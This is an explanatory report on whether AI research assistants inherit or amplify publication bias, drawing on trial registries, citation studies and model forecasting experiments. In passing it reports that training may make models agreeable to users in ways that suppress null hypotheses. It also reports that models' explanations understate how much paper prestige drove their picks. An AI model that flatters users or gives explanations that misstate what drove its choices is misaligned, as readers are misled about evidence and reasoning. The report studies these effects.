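# Whether AI summaries of research inherit or amplify publication bias

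## Publication bias and how AI tools summarize research

Publication bias occurs when a study's results affect whether it is published. Studies that find an effect appear in journals more often than studies that find none. Even a reader who collects every published paper on a question has a selected sample, which usually makes the effect look larger than it is. Researchers have complained about this since at least the 1950s.

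Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce it, now do much of that reading. They search for papers, read them and write summaries of whole fields. When the papers are a skewed sample, a summary can preserve, increase or reduce the skew. In *Ending publication bias*, a consensus statement that grew out of a workshop of researchers, editors and funders, Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025) warn that AI models trained on incomplete data can magnify the problem. Whether they do has to be measured, and the answer may differ from one stage of summarizing to the next.

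### Publication bias, selective reporting and p-hacking

Most publication bias starts with the significance test. A study estimates an effect size, such as the difference between two groups in standard deviations. It also reports a standard error, which measures how far chance typically pushes such an estimate from the truth. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen about 5% of the time if there were no effect. A null result is one that does not show the effect tested for, usually because the estimate falls short of that threshold. Small studies of real effects often produce null results, so a null result does not prove that the effect is zero.

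If researchers test whether a sleeping pill increases total hours slept, find no significant difference and therefore never write the paper, the result is publication bias, also called the file drawer problem. If they publish but leave out hours slept and lead with the time patients took to fall asleep, because it happened to improve, they are engaging in selective reporting, which means leaving out or changing outcomes or analyses because of how they came out. If they keep hours slept but rerun the analysis, dropping some patients, splitting the sample by age and adjusting for weight, until one version is statistically significant, and then report that version, they are p-hacking. The term comes from the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.

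These differences matter for correcting the research record. Publication bias keeps an entire study out of the literature, though a trial registry, where researchers publicly record trials before they start, may show that the study existed. Selective reporting leaves a paper that readers can check against the registered plan. A p-hacked paper can report the registered outcome as planned, but with an inflated estimate. In practice the categories overlap, since a researcher who p-hacks also leaves out the analyses that failed. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) groups them all as "selection on significance" because the causes can't be separated in its data.

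### Evidence from complete sets of studies

Published papers are poor evidence of what went unpublished. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that if results are more likely to be published when they probably reflect large true effects, the published record can look exactly like an honest record from a field with larger true effects. In that case, no test on the published numbers can tell the two apart. The best direct evidence of publication bias therefore comes from cases where someone kept a list of every study.

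The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a record of drug trials that includes unpublished ones. A company seeking approval for a medicine must register every trial it intends to rely on, state in advance how it will measure and analyse the outcome, and submit the results whatever they show. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the matching journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA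 had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

The drugs also looked more effective than they were. A meta-analysis, which statistically pools effect sizes from several studies, gave an effect size of 0.31 from the FDA's data and 0.41 from the journals, an inflation of 32%. For single drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. In the FDA's data, published trials averaged 0.37 and unpublished trials averaged 0.15. Publication bias, the loss of whole trials, therefore roughly accounts for the rise from 0.31 to 0.37. The remaining 0.04 comes from differences between the journals' and the FDA's results for the same trials, and much of that is selective reporting. Nine of the articles omitted the planned main result, and two placed it behind a more favorable one.

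Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the 2008 analysis for four newer drugs, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients, and found that reporting had improved. All 15 positive trials were published. Of the other 15, 7 were published with their null results clearly reported, compared with 4 of 37 for the older drugs (a count slightly revised since 2008). Six of the 15 were never published. The remaining two were published only in one pooled article, which used a different method from the planned one to handle dropouts and led with a significant combined result. The article didn't report the two separate null results until the fifth page of its results section.

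For these newer drugs, the effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA data, half the earlier gap. When the analysis counts only doses that the FDA clearly approved, the effect is 0.33 in both sources. This match is only partly reassuring, because the FDA approves doses that did well, and companies tend to report trials of those doses fully. Still, Turner and colleagues found no missing trials or altered outcomes for the two newest drugs. The analysis covers only four drugs from one class, none approved after 2013, so it provides little evidence about medicine as a whole.

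Complete lists of the studies researchers have conducted are rarer outside medicine. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) uses one from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers who win a competitive review. Every study had passed that review and met the programme's sample size requirements, so weak design is a poor explanation for why some went unpublished. Of 221 studies run between 2002 and 2012, about 60% of those with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. The gap arose at the writing stage, as researchers never wrote up 65% of the null studies. Among studies that were written up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to publication.

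A follow-up covering applications from 2012 to 2018 suggests that this, too, has improved. *Knowledge Production Processes*, a 2023 working paper by Moniz, Druckman and Freese, reports that 46% of null studies from the same programme were published, against 75% of significant ones, and that the share of null studies never written up had fallen to 28%. Journals accepted submitted null and significant studies at almost the same rate. The 2025 journal version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, also concludes that the problem persists, but at a substantially lower level.

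No one has a full list of the studies conducted in a whole discipline, so estimates of publication bias at that scale are rougher. Briggs and colleagues used language models, checked against expert coding, to classify about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the statistical papers reported only null findings in their abstracts, and over 90% highlighted a significant one. Under generous assumptions about how often studies should succeed, significant results would have to be at least ten times as likely as null results to be published. Under assumptions the researchers find more realistic, they would have to be closer to a hundred times as likely.

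Registered Reports in psychology offer a partial check on such numbers, because journals commit to publishing them before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The choice of which hypotheses to submit as Registered Reports may explain part of that gap, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it.

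Missing results are not always null results, though. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) traced hypotheses that economists had registered before running randomized trials. Eight or nine years later, 58% had no available result. Yet 64% of the available results were null, and when the team persuaded researchers to report more, the additional results had the same mix as the earlier ones. Some of the missing results had never existed, because the intervention failed or nobody collected the data. Such gaps waste research but don't necessarily inflate the average. The 32% figure for older antidepressants comes from one literature, so it isn't a valid correction factor for others.

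### Why null results stay in the drawer

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, tested how researchers react to a null result when everything else about a study stays the same. They gave 480 economists from leading departments four short descriptions of studies each. For each description, they randomly assigned the reader to see either a large main estimate or one close to zero. One described a trial that gave $8,000 in aid to low-income students. The aid raised the share completing a bachelor's degree by 6.6 percentage points in one version and 1.1 points in the other, with the same sample and the same standard error of 2.9 points.

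The economists judged the null versions 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, and rated them 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and 0.33 lower in importance. Journal editors penalized the null versions about as much as doctoral students did.

The data do not fit well with either of two reasonable defences of this reaction, that a null result might be a sign of hidden flaws or that journals might sensibly favour surprising findings. When the description added that experts had forecast a large effect, which made the null result the surprising outcome, the penalty grew by a further 6.3 points. In a second experiment, 95 graduate students and early-career researchers mistakenly judged the null versions to be less precisely estimated, by 1.27 standard deviations, although the experiment gave them the same precision.

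The experiment is limited because only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, and they reported their beliefs about publication rather than accepting or rejecting real papers. Those beliefs seem too pessimistic compared with the survey experiments, where journals accepted submitted null results about as often as significant ones. Equal acceptance does not fully rule out bias among editors, since researchers may submit only their most convincing null results. But even a mistaken belief can keep researchers from writing up null results. Franco and colleagues received detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up a null study, and 15 of them had given up because they thought such a result had no chance of publication. Two others later published papers supporting their original hypothesis, using smaller and less representative samples.

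### A worked example with 100 studies

Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations, and 100 teams each test it in a sound study with a standard error of 0.20. Their estimates form a bell curve around 0.20. To count as significant, an estimate must exceed 1.96 × 0.20, or about 0.39, which is nearly double the true effect. About 17 studies get a significant result, and because only high estimates are significant, those 17 average 0.50. The other 83 average 0.14, and all 100 together average 0.20, the true effect.

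Now let every significant study reach print, along with one in five of the rest.

| | Studies run | Average estimate | Studies in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 17 | 0.50 | 17 |
| Not significant | 83 | 0.14 | about 17 |
| All studies run | 100 | 0.20 | |
| All studies in print | | 0.32 | about 34 |

The published average is (17 × 0.50 + 16.6 × 0.14) / 33.6, or about 0.32, which overstates the effect by roughly 60%. Half of the published papers report significant results, compared with 17% of the studies that teams ran. The example assumes that significant results are five times as likely to be published as other results. That ratio is higher than the three to one in the older survey experiments and lower than any that Briggs and colleagues estimate for political science.

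Reading more papers does not fix this. A standard meta-analysis of the 34 published studies would give an estimate of 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.39, which excludes the true value. If ten times as many teams ran the study under the same filter, the interval would narrow around the same wrong estimate.

The filter distorts large effects much less. With a true effect of 0.80 and the same standard error, about 98 of the 100 studies are significant, so the filter removes almost nothing and the published average is 0.81. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) simulates a research field with the same kind of filter, which keeps every significant result and drops null results at a fixed rate. It also finds that the distortion falls mainly on small effects, which are the most common. Published papers are therefore most misleading on questions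 about modest benefits, where readers most need a careful summary.

### How an AI research assistant produces a summary

An AI research assistant is a tool that uses a language model to search for studies and write a summary with citations. The traditional counterpart is the systematic review, in which experts search for, appraise and combine all relevant studies by a method fixed in advance, often over many months. An assistant can answer in minutes, usually without a method fixed in advance. Products differ in detail but follow much the same steps, and the 0.32 in the example can change at several of them.

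Before anyone asks a model a question, its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which can include abstracts, textbooks and news stories about research. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The model stores the results of this training as numerical weights, not as a catalogue of papers, and these weights influence which answers it is likely to give even before it looks anything up. In the example, 66 of the 100 studies produced no paper for the model to learn from.

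The assistant turns a user's question into one or more search queries and runs them against an index of papers. Some searches match words, while others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A ranking step then selects which papers to keep, which can change the sample again. Suppose the assistant keeps ten of the 34 published studies, and eight of the ten are significant because significant studies appear in better-known journals and collect more citations. The average across those ten is now 0.43.

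The software then passes the chosen texts to the model, which extracts from each what the researchers tested, on whom, and what they found. The text may be the full paper or only the abstract. A model given only the abstract can miss null results that the authors reported in the paper but left out of the abstract. The abstract may also contain spin, which is wording that makes a study's results sound more favourable than the data warrant.

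The assistant then has to weigh the studies against one another. A meta-analyst does this with a formula that gives more precise studies more influence. A language model may use no explicit formula and instead form an overall judgement as it writes the answer. An assistant with statistical software could also correct for publication bias, for example with a selection model, which estimates how the chance of publication depends on a study's result and adjusts the pooled effect accordingly.

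Last, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. By this point, verbs may have replaced the numbers, and the same 34 papers can be cited for "improves", "may improve" or "has been shown to improve".

### The bias ratio

Comparing these stages requires a common measure. The bias ratio is this report's own yardstick and has no standing in the research literature. It divides the error of an AI summary's effect estimate by the error of the plain published average:

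bias ratio = |summary's estimate − true effect| ÷ |published average − true effect|

In the example, the published average is off by 0.12. A summary that reports 0.32 has a ratio of 1, so it has inherited the bias. The assistant that kept eight significant studies out of ten and reported their average of 0.43 is off by 0.23. Its ratio is about 1.9, so it has amplified the bias. If another assistant also searches trial registries and recovers half of the missing null studies, its average falls to about 0.23 and its ratio to roughly a quarter. That assistant has reduced the bias, which careful reading of the published papers alone would not have guaranteed.

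The measure requires the true effect or a good estimate of it, such as the FDA's figure for antidepressants, so it can be calculated only for the few literatures where somebody kept a complete list of studies or where later, better studies settled the question. It is undefined when the published average is already right, as with the newer antidepressants at their clearly approved doses, because the formula then divides by zero. It also ignores the direction of an error. In the example, a summary that overcorrects to 0.08 and one that repeats 0.32 both score 1, although they would lead a doctor to opposite mistakes.

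The ratio's largest limitation is that it doesn't measure certainty. A tool can amplify bias without changing the estimate. For example, a summary might report 0.32, omit the confidence interval and call the benefit well established. Its ratio is exactly 1, but it leaves readers more confident in a wrong number than the published papers justify. A second summary might report the same 0.32 and add that most of the null studies have probably never been published. It also scores 1, even though it gives readers a reason to expect a smaller effect.

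## What models absorb from a one-sided literature in training

A language model trained mostly on writing about successes may assign too high a probability to success in general, and an AI research assistant built on it could reproduce that bias in its summaries. This hypothesis is hard to test, and most of the evidence for it has at least one other plausible explanation.

### How skewed text could produce skewed expectations

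If abstracts that begin "Compared with placebo, the drug" usually go on to report an improvement, training raises the probability that the model assigns to an improvement after those words. In the example of 100 studies, 17% of all results were significant, but half of the published ones were. A model that learned perfectly from only the published papers would put the chance of a significant result at about 50%, which is correct for published papers but too high for experiments overall.

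This expectation could affect a summary even when the assistant supplies the studies. A model may fill a gap in an abstract with whatever usually goes there, so that "a trend towards improvement" becomes "improved". It could also give less weight to a null trial that conflicts with the usual pattern.

However, none of this follows from the skew alone, because training text can also include registry records, critical reviews and two decades of writing about the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings do not hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. A model could learn from that writing that published effects tend to be too large.

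### A proposed test

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that a model trained mostly on positive results inherits "a distorted model of science in which most experiments succeed". The paper reports no experiments but proposes two. In the first, researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from the US trial registry and give several models only the information available at the start: the hypothesis, drug, disease, phase and design. Each model would estimate each trial's probability of success, and the researchers would compare the estimates with the outcomes. The paper predicts that models will assign inflated probabilities to trials that failed.

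The second experiment would repeat the same questions with added context: related successful trials, related failed trials, both, or both with an analysis of why the failures occurred. The paper predicts that successes alone will make forecasts worse than no context. This experiment is closer to what an assistant does, because searching a biased literature returns mostly successes.

The first design can make an unbiased model look too optimistic. Suppose 60% of trials succeed, and a model that can't tell which ones will succeed gives every trial a 60% chance. Its forecasts are right on average, but it still gives the failed trials a 60% chance. A better check for bias compares the average forecast across all trials with the actual success rate.

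Even a clear overestimate would not show that missing null results caused it. To test this, the paper suggests measuring publication bias separately in several medical subfields and checking whether models make larger errors where the bias is worse. No published study appears to have run any of these tests as described, but several have run similar ones.

### Forecasts of real trials

An earlier study seems to support the prediction. In *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) had older language models classify trials as successes or failures. GPT-3.5 identified fewer than 1% of the failures and GPT-4 about 6%, while HINT, a specialized model that uses structured data on drugs, diseases and eligibility criteria, identified 47%. The GPT-3.5 result covers more than 2,000 trials, but the GPT-4 result only about 40. Two-way classification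 also exaggerates any tendency to predict success, since a model that gave every trial a 55% chance of success would classify them all as successes.

In the closest test so far, models were too pessimistic, the opposite of what one would expect from training on a literature that favors positive results. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four newer models the records of 675 phase 3 cancer trials and asked how likely each trial was to finish. The average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71% for GPT-5.5, while 75% of the trials finished. The models' recall was also too pessimistic, since between 30% and 53% of the trials that a model identified from memory as stopped early had finished.

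However, a completed trial can still find that the drug does nothing, and only 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's wider dataset were recorded as stopped for futility or lack of efficacy. The prompts behind those averages also included the number of patients enrolled. For a stopped trial, the registry gives the number enrolled before it stopped, so low figures may have lowered the forecasts.

Fezzi's study also shows that past trials make poor test material, because models may recognise them from training. Given only a trial's design, with the title and registry number removed, the models produced the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Fezzi then withheld enrolment from the models and tested them on 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Claude's ranking score fell from 0.90 on the original set to 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing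 and 1 is perfect. Some of that drop may reflect a harder set of trials. *CT Open* (2026) is a live platform for trial prediction designed to avoid testing models on trials they have already seen.

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, asked models to predict the size of the effect instead, which matters more for a summary. The test set contained 878 comparisons between treatment and control groups, from 655 trials that posted results in 2023 or later. Working only from the registered protocol, Claude Sonnet 5 had 57% less squared error than if it had predicted the average effect every time. Recall may have helped, since none of these trials falls after the end of its training data. Its 90% intervals contained the actual result only 70% of the time, and those of smaller models did so 58% to 63% of the time.

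These models are therefore overconfident about trial effects, but squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so the scores don't show whether the models are optimistic. Koyun has released the model outputs, so anyone could subtract the actual effects from the predicted ones and take the average. A clearly positive average would be far better evidence of optimism than any of the results above.

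### Simulated participants and inflated effects

Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments. They describe a participant and a situation, then ask the model many times to answer as that person would. Many published effects are exaggerated, so exaggerated effects in these simulations look like a sign of inherited bias.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) summarizes large replications by Cui, Li and Zhou in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the published main effects from dozens of psychology experiments. The simulated effects were often larger than the human ones, and some were significant where the original study had reported a null result. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), this tendency to exaggerate has led to proposals that researchers use models mainly to rank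 interventions, not to estimate the size of their effects.

Part of the inflation comes from measuring these effect sizes in standard deviations. If two groups of people differ by half a point on a scale and their answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect size is 0.33. If a model reproduces that half-point difference but its answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect size is 5.

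Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found this pattern when they varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At the two lowest settings, 12 simulated effects exceeded 4.0, and the largest reached 21.6. No effect in the human project they used for comparison, including the original studies, exceeded 2.0. A model could not have learned an effect of 21.6 from a literature that contains none near that size. Low spread in the answers also makes significance easier to reach, which may explain some of the cases where the simulations produced a significant result and people did not.

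The size of the exaggeration also varies greatly between models. Hoq and Weninger used language models to repeat an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried a credibility label from an AI system. After accounting for political affiliation, the label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 16.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the three models. All three presumably learned from much the same published research, so publication bias is a poor explanation for such a wide gap. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that results from small or old models are weak evidence about current ones.

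### Predicting which findings replicate

If a model has simply absorbed published claims, its simulated participants should reproduce findings that later failed to replicate as well as those that held up. Saynova and colleagues tested this with 14 text-only studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 behavioural studies with larger samples. Nine had replicated and five had not. Four models, each run at three or four temperatures, generated 1,000 simulated responses for each experimental set-up.

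The models seldom reproduced the findings that had failed to replicate. In 9 of the 15 combinations of model and temperature, they reproduced none of the failed findings for which they gave usable answers. That counts against the idea that models simply inherit the literature's bias, but they also missed many of the sound findings, partly because their answers were sometimes too uniform to show any effect. Among settings that kept most of the studies, Mistral 7B had the best F1 score, 0.77. F1 combines the share of sound findings a model identifies with how often it is right when it calls a finding sound. Calling all 14 studies replicable would have scored 0.78. The project published its results in 2018, so the models may also have learned about the failures in training.

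Newer projects are larger, but they don't yet settle the question. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for AI agents that assess whether social and behavioural findings replicate. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) compares models' re-analyses of 180 published studies with the original findings. Re-analysis tests whether the original data support the reported numbers. Every published study could pass that test and the literature could still be badly skewed, because unpublished studies have no reported numbers to check.

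### Why models rarely propose null hypotheses

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, the largest study in this area, examines the hypotheses models propose. Researchers extracted puzzles from a pool of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 models propose as many hypotheses for each puzzle as the preprint's authors had. They counted substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect is absent. In one example, the authors predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their hostility towards the other party, while GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce it.

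Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the papers that proposed one, no model did. The gap remained when models received the paper's introduction, and for 2026 journal articles that had no preprint and were very unlikely to be in the training data. Models do sometimes propose null hypotheses unprompted. For example, Gemma 3 12B suggested that gut bacteria have no effect on the lifespan of fruit flies when their diets are the same.

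The paper suggests the file drawer effect as one possible cause. But proposing a null hypothesis is different from expecting a null result. Scientists often get null results but almost never set out to find them, because a study usually starts from a hunch that something matters. A model could propose null hypotheses as rarely as scientists do, or even more rarely, and still forecast results accurately. The comparison also favours the authors, who may have had pilot data and sometimes write their hypotheses after seeing the results.

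### Agreeableness as a rival explanation

The later stage of training, which rewards answers that people rate highly, can also teach a model to please the user. If this stage suppresses null hypotheses, base models, which have not gone through it, should propose more of them. The same study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The tuned version proposed 71% fewer nulls than the base version for Qwen3-4B and 91% fewer for Ministral-3B, but 3% more for OLMo-3-7B. The researchers see no consistent pattern, which is fair for three small models. Still, missing papers don't easily explain two drops of that size, since both versions of each model share the same initial training.

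Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism in probability judgements more generally. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios from areas such as business, health and everyday life, and asked separately for the percentage chances of success and failure. The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100. Fourteen models scored above zero, and Cho and Koshiyama class them as optimistic. But the score alone doesn't show optimism, because a model that puts success at 40% and failure at 70% also scores +10.

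The scores are better evidence that later training changes how models judge probabilities. Later training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by up to 41 points. Of the 11 base models tested, six scored above zero and five below, which shows no common tilt from the initial training. This score could miss one, though. Prompt wording mattered much less. Changing the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or "your friend" moved the score by less than 2 points in the two models tested.

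### When the model has the studies in front of it

Any such expectation matters for a summary mainly if it survives once the model has the evidence. Cho and Koshiyama included 15 scenarios that stated the probability outright, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the tilt disappeared. This is reassuring when a model copies a pooled estimate from a meta-analysis, but less so when it has ten conflicting abstracts and no single number to copy.

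What a model learned in training can also influence how it handles a text it is given. Windisch and colleagues (2026) tested models on biomedical papers and found that they performed above chance when given only a paper's title or only its DOI, the code that identifies it. Performance fell slightly when the text was paired with a different paper's DOI. In Fezzi's study, the models ranked the 675 trials almost as well from the title and registry number alone as from the full record without enrolment. The stored knowledge was not necessarily too positive in either case, but an assistant that summarizes a well-known trial may draw on other papers about it as well as on the text it retrieved.

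## Which studies AI search tools find and cite

An AI assistant can summarize only the studies that its search returns and its model selects. If either step favours significant results, the summary will overstate an effect by more than the published papers do. People cite significant results more often than null ones, and models asked for references favour famous papers. Researchers have barely tested whether AI tools also favour positive results regardless of how famous the papers are.

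### How semantic search ranks papers

Semantic search compares embeddings instead of matching words. The developer computes an embedding in advance for every title and abstract in the index, usually a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding too and measures how closely the question's list, q, points in the same direction as each document's list, d:

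similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The score is 1 when the directions match and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The tool keeps the highest-scoring papers and often re-ranks them with a second model.

The formula does not include statistical significance, but *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on publication bias in AI systems that do research, argues that the ranking can favour positive results anyway. A question about whether a drug improves sleep is worded much like the abstract of a successful trial, while the record of a failed trial may focus on methods or use different language. This is plausible, but an abstract stating that the drug "did not improve sleep" shares its topic and most of its words with the question, so it may score almost as high. A null result that the abstract never mentions is a bigger problem.

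### Published null results that searches miss

In *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias*, Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019) looked for cohort studies (which follow groups of people over time) that reported on diesel exhaust and bladder cancer. They searched broadly for diesel and any cancer, then read the full texts. Of the 28 studies they found, only 12 mentioned the bladder in the title, abstract or keywords, so a normal search for bladder cancer missed the other 16.

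Pooling the 12 easily found studies gave a relative risk of 1.10, or a 10% higher risk among exposed people. Pooling all 28 gave 1.03. Neither estimate differed significantly from no effect. The comparison also covers only one topic, chosen because its studies tend to measure many diseases at once. The missed studies were mostly small, with 19% of the expected cancer cases between them, which limited how much they could shift the estimate. The search missed them even though their full text reported the bladder results.

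Semantic search might find some of these papers, because an abstract about diesel exhaust and lung cancer is fairly close in meaning to a question about bladder cancer. But a model that reads only the abstract will find no bladder cancer result in it.

Null results also attract fewer citations. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 52 studies of citation bias, the tendency to cite papers because of what they found. Papers with significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as papers without them. Papers whose authors explicitly claimed support for their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many. The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, a chemical used in plastics, found a ratio of about 1.5 that remained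 after adjusting for study design.

Those figures describe human authors. An AI tool could also favor significant papers if its ranking uses citation counts, or if its model has learned which papers are famous. In the example of 100 studies, 34 were published, and their average effect was 0.32, while the true effect was 0.20. If a tool picks significant papers at twice the rate of the others, the average becomes (2 × 17 × 0.50 + 16.6 × 0.14) / (2 × 17 + 16.6), or about 0.38. The table gives the average for other rates, including the 1.6 from human citations.

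| Rate of picking significant papers, relative to others | Average effect | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 1.6 times | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Only significant papers | 0.50 | 2.5 |

A tool that keeps all 34 papers stays in the first row however it ranks them. Selection matters only when there are more papers than fit in the answer, which is normal for a popular question.

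### References that models produce from memory

In the first experiments on how models cite, the models had no search tools. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the citations in 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest references to replace them. The suggested papers that existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue.

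*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment across all the main fields of research. The researchers gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. Fewer than half of the roughly 275,000 suggestions matched a real publication. Of those that did, about 90% were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

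Part of this may be due to the limits of a model's memory. A model is more likely to recall a famous paper's title correctly because it appears many times in training text, while an obscure title may come out garbled and drop out of the analysis. The researchers checked for this by comparing the real papers the model suggested with only the most cited of each author's references. The gap did not close, which leaves less room for that explanation.

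Tian, Liu and Bu (2024) reached a different conclusion in an earlier study, *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers*. They asked three chatbots for 50 key papers in each of four areas of AI and found no extra preference for highly cited work. However, they compared the answers with a list of classics they had compiled by sorting papers by citations, so even a strong preference for highly cited papers would look normal.

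### Choosing from a blinded list

An AI assistant with a search engine can choose references from its search results instead of recalling them from memory. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied that choice separately. The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts, invented the authors, reassigned the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. Each prompt showed a model 30 randomly chosen papers and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten.

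Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts. If the models had chosen papers at random, the most cited tenth of the papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. That tenth actually received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Although each paper appeared in about 30 prompts, the number of papers a model never cited ranged from 2 to 20.

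The models also tended to favour the same papers. The average correlation between two models' preferences was at least 0.65, and it was almost as high for models from different companies as for models from the same company, so a second opinion from another company's model is less independent than it may seem. Splitting the work evenly among all eleven models removed only 28% of the excess overlap between their reference lists.

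Eight human experts completed 53 of the same prompts and showed no comparable preference. The tenth of papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, close to the 18.7% expected by chance on this smaller set. The equivalent share for the models was 24.5% to 31.9%. The models also wrote reviews, while the experts only picked papers, but the gap remained when the models only listed papers. One expert completed most of the prompts, but the overall result was the same without that person. The human sample is still small, so it could miss weak preferences that the experts share.

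The models responded mainly to what the abstracts were about. Their preferences followed the content even when the researchers reworded the abstracts or moved them to different author names and list positions. Content explained about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's choices, and the invented publication details, mainly the surnames, explained about half of the rest. The models tended to favour core methods and theory over applied work.

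The result depended on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and did no worse than chance. A user who asks for every relevant study, instead of the best ten, may avoid much of this bias.

Alemohammad and colleagues then repeated the task over twelve rounds with eight of the models. After each round, the 120 papers a model had written joined the pool, so by the last round only one paper in twelve was real. At the start, the models cited a real paper 33% of the times they saw it. By the end, the figure was 63% on average and 92% for the strongest model, while the rate for generated papers stayed close to chance. The real papers' share of all citations still fell to about 16%, because they made up so little of the pool.

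This could have happened even if the preference stayed the same, because a real paper's strongest competition is other real papers, and it is chosen more often as they become scarce. The researchers confirmed this within single rounds, where the same paper did better on lists that happened to contain fewer real ones. Being cited never raised a paper's chance of appearing again, so the experiment leaves out the feedback that a search engine ranking by citations would add.

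### Swapping prestige signals

Real search tools usually show the model a paper's venue and citation count. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested how this information affects models' recommendations. They wrote 250 questions about computer science, gave eight models ten candidate papers for each, and asked for the best one. They then swapped the venues, citation counts and author credentials between high-prestige and low-prestige papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The models' choices changed in 39.2% of cases overall, ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

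That headline figure probably overstates the effect of prestige. The models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Only 40.9% of the changed choices moved to a paper with a higher prestige score. The totals are better evidence that prestige affects the choices. Papers that started with the best credentials received 52.1% of the choices, but only 32.5% after losing those credentials. Papers that started with the weakest credentials rose from 11.8% to 20.2% after gaining the best ones.

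In another version, the researchers gave elite credentials to only one mid-ranking paper. The models chose that paper 27.1% of the time, compared with an expected 25.6%. Prestige clearly affects which papers models recommend, but the strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the altered paper slightly less often than expected.

Telling the models to judge solely by the abstract cut the share of changed choices from 44.2% to 31.4%, but a milder instruction to ignore fame and citation counts raised it by about 4 points across the three strongest models. Mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much faster than its effect on their choices, so the explanations were a poor guide to their behaviour.

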